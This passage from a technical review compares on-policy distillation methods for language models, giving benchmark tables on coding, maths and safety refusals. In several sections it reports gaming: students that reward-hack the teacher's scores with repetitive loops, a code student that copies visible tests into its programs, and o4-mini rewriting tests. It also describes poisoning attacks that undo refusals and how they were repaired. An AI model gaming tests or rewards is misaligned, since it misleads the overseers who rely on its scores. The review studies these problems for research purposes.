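| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| On-policy, reverse KL over the student's top 128 tokens | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
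| On-policy, written token only | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

Both on-policy versions improved the student, while fine-tuning on the teacher's runs made it worse. The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because He and colleagues kept the teacher's failed runs, which a developer would discard. They acknowledge that training only on the teacher's successful runs would probably recover part of the difference.

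Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, compared students fine-tuned only on a teacher's correct answers with students trained by plain on-policy distillation. In three mathematics settings, the fine-tuned students answered 27.0%, 17.5% and 65.9% of problems correctly, and the on-policy students answered 25.8%, 15.2% and 66.1%. Training on teacher text filtered for correctness can thus work as well as on-policy training, at least in mathematics.

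The student's starting level may also matter, because a model that already works well as an agent has less to gain and more to lose from copying another model's way of working. Fine-tuning on a teacher's runs, even unfiltered ones, roughly doubled the SWE-bench Verified scores of SERA's 32-billion-parameter students, but they started at about 24%, while Qwen3.5-9B started at 58%.

On-policy training takes a lot of compute because the student has to keep producing new runs for the teacher to score. He and colleagues therefore tried an offline version: the student writes all its runs before training, and the teacher scores them once. This reduced the compute for the 9-billion-parameter student from 1,024 GPU-hours to 416. With the written-token reward and a different set of training tasks, the offline student resolved 63.7% of Verified, 36.5% of Pro and 46.0% of Multilingual. The online student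 resolved 61.3%, 38.7% and 43.1%. Training on text that the student wrote seems to matter more than having it write new text after every update.

The offline version also worked when the teacher and student split text into tokens differently. GLM-4.5-Air, a student with 106 billion parameters, rose from 35.8% to 39.7% on SWE-bench Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its teacher. The student's developer still needs the teacher's token probabilities, so on-policy distillation mostly suits open models and companies that distil their own models.

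### Students that repeat themselves while the loss improves

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on reverse KL with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. The model began to repeat itself severely, although the loss kept falling. This severe repetition did not occur when they used the written-token reward instead.

A shortcut in the calculation may be responsible. Comparing every possible token at every position would take too much memory, so the loss covers only the set $\mathcal{V}$ of tokens that the student considers most likely:

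$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \frac{p^s(v)}{Z} \log \frac{p^s(v)}{p^t(v)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p^s(v)$$

If student and teacher agree on every token in $\mathcal{V}$, this loss is 0. But the student can lower it to about −0.01 by reducing all of those probabilities by 1%. The lost probability goes to tokens outside $\mathcal{V}$, where the loss doesn't compare the student with the teacher. Full reverse KL avoids this fault because it can't fall below zero. He et al. present the fault as a possible but unproven cause. They suggest that the Qwen student avoided the problem because it agreed more closely with its teacher at the start.

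In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in mathematics with the written-token reward, so the shortcut can't be the only cause. After Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 99.4% of the student's answers ran into the length limit and 38% were badly repetitive. The teacher's own answers were never badly repetitive and rarely ran into the limit. Yet even before training, the teacher scored the student's longest and most repetitive answers above the others, probably because the next line of a loop is easy to predict once it has started, even for a model that would never have started it.

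This was reward hacking, with the teacher's probabilities as the flawed test, so a developer should read some of the student's answers during training and not rely on the loss. Two changes raised average accuracy on four contests. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit raised it from 10.2% to 13.2%, and starting from a student already fine-tuned on written solutions raised it to 16.4%.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether successful on-policy distillation teaches a student anything new. In one teacher-student pairing, it raised the student's accuracy on contest problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. But given hundreds of attempts per problem, the original student solved 73 problems at least once, while students trained with two different teachers solved 65 and 63. After extra attempts and a check by hand, there was no problem that only a trained student could solve. Training had made the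 student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Nobody has repeated this check with code. If the result holds for code, on-policy distillation can raise pass@1, but a student that lacks a skill would need to learn it from examples.

### A close teacher and two stronger ones

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B with three different teachers. One teacher was the same model after 124 rounds of reinforcement learning on programming problems, and the other two were stronger models from later Qwen releases. The test had 172 competitive programming problems, with partial credit and a maximum score of 100. The table shows the results after ten training updates, with one figure for each run.

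| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Student's median reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.10 | 56,900 |
| Student's own improved copy | 14.65 | 14.03, 13.61, 13.00 | 50,600–54,200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | 3.71, 3.65 | 3,000–3,800 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 34.99 | 3.07, 3.40 | 1,400–1,600 |

Training with the weakest teacher nearly doubled the student's score, while training with either of the two stronger teachers roughly halved it. The students of the stronger teachers almost stopped reasoning, but this doesn't fully explain their low scores, because in another run with the 27-billion-parameter teacher, the student kept reasoning for a median of 51,000 tokens and still scored only 4.53.

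Before training, Ma had each teacher score the same answers from the original student. As a geometric average, the improved copy gave the student's reasoning tokens about 98% of the probability the student had given them, while the stronger teachers gave them 88% to 89%. This difference compounds over the tens of thousands of tokens in each answer. The stronger teachers assigned lower probabilities than the student almost everywhere in its text, not just at its mistakes, so their scores gave it little guidance on what to fix.

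A repeat of the experiment in mathematics, for which Ma had published a prediction in advance, gave the same result. A 1.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 47.4% to 55.2% when the teacher was an improved copy of itself, but only to 48.2% when the teacher was a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. *Ask to Distill* also found that its stronger teacher produced a weaker student.

These results leave open whether closeness to the student makes a teacher better. Both winning teachers were derived from their students, and the mathematics teacher had already been trained on the problems used to train its student. When Ma used the same improved copy to teach a different code student, fine-tuned on Flash's solutions, the average score fell by 1.28 points, which could be chance. That result doesn't refute the idea either, because the copy was much further from this student.

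A study by He and colleagues used the same student, Qwen3.5-9B, with a teacher of the same size as one of Ma's, and the student improved. It is hard to say why, because the teachers came from different releases and the tasks and training settings also differed. GLM-4.5-Air also gained more from DeepSeek's model than from GLM-5.2, which is from its own developer, so a shared family name is a poor guide to how close a teacher is to its student. A developer can measure the gap between them on a few dozen of the student's answers before training, but a short trial run with each teacher would be more reliable.

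Training an improved copy also takes a lot of compute. Ma's copy took about 1,243 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 57 for the distillation, and the students still scored slightly below it. On-policy distillation from such a teacher makes sense mainly when the teacher already exists and a developer wants to pass its skill to a related model.

### Copied tests and a limit on unlikely text

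Since the teacher's probabilities are an imperfect guide to quality, developers often add a reward for passing tests. Zimmer and colleagues used that reward alone to train Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on about 4,000 programming problems. The student received a reward of 1 when its program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and its prompts included the tests. It reached a pass@1 of 92.0% on 500 MBPP problems by copying the visible tests into its programs. A judge model found sound reasoning behind a passing program in only 1.8% of cases. Unlike most of the small models in the arithmetic game, this student learned to cheat from the reward alone.

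The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, with a weight $\lambda$. Zimmer and colleagues object that such a penalty adds up over the whole answer, so a student can make up for one terrible step with a lot of text that the teacher finds unremarkable. They set a limit instead. Each token costs $C_t = -\log p^t(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and at no point in the answer may the average cost so far exceed $d$:

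$$\max_{T \ge 1} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \le d$$

An answer that breaks the limit scores −20, even if its program works. With $d = -\log(1/4)$, or about 1.39, the student's tokens must have a geometric average probability of at least one quarter under the teacher at every point.

Suppose the teacher gives each of the first five tokens of an answer a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 95 a probability of 0.95. The answer fails because the average negative log-probability over the first five tokens is 4.6, which is above the limit, even though the average over all 100 tokens is 0.28, well below it.

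But if the same five tokens come at the end, the average never rises above 0.28 and the answer passes. The method stops later text from making up for an early fault, but a long, ordinary beginning can still make up for a late one, so the limit is less strict than the name "weakest link" suggests. Zimmer and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this, in which the largest value permitted for a single token grows with its position.

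The table gives the results on MBPP. "Sound" means that the program passed and the judge found no error in the reasoning.

| Training | Pass@1 | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Test reward only | 92.0% | 1.8% |
| With penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| With penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 50.4% | 34.0% |
| With limit, $d = -\log(1/4)$ | 45.6% | 34.2% |

The limit and the larger penalty each removed most of the cheating, and the two methods differ by one sound solution out of 500. The limit's advantage is that fewer of its passing programs were unsound. According to the paper's abstract, the method matches the accuracy of pure reinforcement learning. It did in the mathematics experiments, but on code its pass@1 was half as high, because most of pure reinforcement learning's 92.0% came from copied tests.

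Zimmer and colleagues checked 60 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but those verdicts were about mathematics. For code, hidden tests would have given stronger evidence, and keeping some tests out of the prompt might have prevented much of the copying without any teacher. The limit also works only if the teacher assigns cheating a low probability. A teacher that sometimes rewrites tests itself, as o4-mini did in the arithmetic game, would assign a student's cheats a higher probability, so the limit might not block them.

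### Passing on refusals that survive further training

On-policy distillation might preserve refusals better than training on a teacher's text, because the teacher can correct the student at the point where it starts to comply. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the teacher. SafeLM's developers had rewritten harmful web pages as safe text, refusals or educational articles before pretraining the model on them. SafeLM keeps refusing after further training more reliably than models that learn to refuse at the end of training, but its general ability is poor.

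The student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size as SafeLM. It wrote answers to prompts from SafeLM's training data, and training reduced the reverse KL between the two models. A second term in the loss trained it on ordinary instructions to preserve its ability. For comparison, another copy of SmolLM2 learned off-policy from text SafeLM wrote. Shang and colleagues then trained every model further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful.

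The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered before and after the mathematics training, averaged over four test sets. The paper calls this the attack success rate. Ability is average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The SafeLM figures are for the version trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Attack success | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 → 0.80 | 27.4 |
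| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58 → 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy distillation | 0.31 → 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation | 0.16 → 5.16 | 48.2 |

The two distilled students were almost equally safe right after distillation. After the mathematics training, the off-policy student answered three times as many harmful requests as the on-policy one. A safety test at that earlier point would not have shown this difference, which matters to developers who adapt a finished student to their own code.

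The off-policy student trained on forward KL and the on-policy student on reverse KL, so either the KL direction or the switch to on-policy training could account for the result. The teacher also mattered. An on-policy student whose teacher had only ordinary safety training went from 1.78% to 15.82%.

The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. After the mathematics training, an on-policy Llama student with 8 billion parameters answered 11.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for one given ordinary safety training. In deliberate attacks where 20% or more of the later training data was harmful, the on-policy SmolLM2 student was no safer than the one given ordinary safety training.

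Shang and colleagues did not measure coding ability or use code in the later training. Their students also practised on safety prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals would survive on-policy distillation on programming exercises. On-policy training can transfer bad behaviour as well as good. In *Imprinting*, on-policy training also passed a teacher's willingness to accept harm to its students.

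### One teacher for safety and one for the task

A single teacher may be good at programming but poor at refusing harmful requests, or the reverse. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two teachers to repair a model after an attacker had slipped harmful examples into its training data. In the main experiments the model had learned to turn questions into SQL queries, and in others to write shell commands.

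The repair starts from the tampered model and uses two frozen teachers of the same size. On harmful prompts, the student learns from the original model, which still refuses them. On task examples, it learns from the tampered model, which has the skill. The table shows the SQL results before and after the repair, in per cent. The attack success rates come from 700 harmful prompts, and the SQL score is the share of queries that exactly matched the correct one.

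| Model | Attack success | SQL score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.1 → 2.4 | 61.1 → 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 → 7.9 | 69.6 → 69.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.3 → 5.3 | 69.3 → 68.9 |

The models needed both teachers to regain most of their refusals and keep their skill. In a separate test on Llama, removing the task teacher lowered the SQL score from 60.7% to 56.3% without making the model safer.

These figures apply when the user's prompt has the same chat template as the repair. With a minimal template, the repaired Llama answered 19.7% of harmful prompts, close to the 18.6% that the original Llama answered with that template before anyone had tampered with it. Guo and colleagues treat the 19.7% as a limit of the repair, but the repair restored the model's original refusals, which were already weaker with that template.

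Despite its title, the paper may not be about on-policy distillation, because its published algorithm trains on stored examples with forward KL and never has the student write an answer. The paper is better evidence for using two teachers than for training students on their own attempts. Its harmful prompts were general, so the SQL and shell experiments measure coding skill but not refusal to write malicious code.

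A developer could still borrow the arrangement by using a large code model to score the student's programs and a frozen copy of the original student to score the student's replies to harmful requests. SafeHold uses its frozen copy only for the first token of each reply. On-policy training could use the copy to correct the student at any point in a reply, even after the student had opened with a refusal.

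### Robustness to reworded tasks and altered code

The code results in these seven studies all come from tasks in their original form, so they don't show whether an on-policy student handles renamed variables or reworded tasks better. None of the studies ran exploit tests on the programs that students wrote.

There is some reason to expect on-policy training to improve robustness. A student that makes a mistake because of an odd variable name tends to build on that mistake, and this training gives it practice at continuing from its own mistakes. But the training still covers only the prompts that the developer chooses. If every task is worded in only one way, the teacher's corrections won't cover the student's responses to other wordings.

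On-policy training would make this fairly easy to fix for task descriptions. The student would answer a reworded task, and the teacher, given the original wording, would score that answer. Adversarially Robust Distillation does much the same with images. The teacher would not have to write any new solutions. A fair test would use new kinds of rewording to compare this student with one trained on-policy on the original wordings alone.
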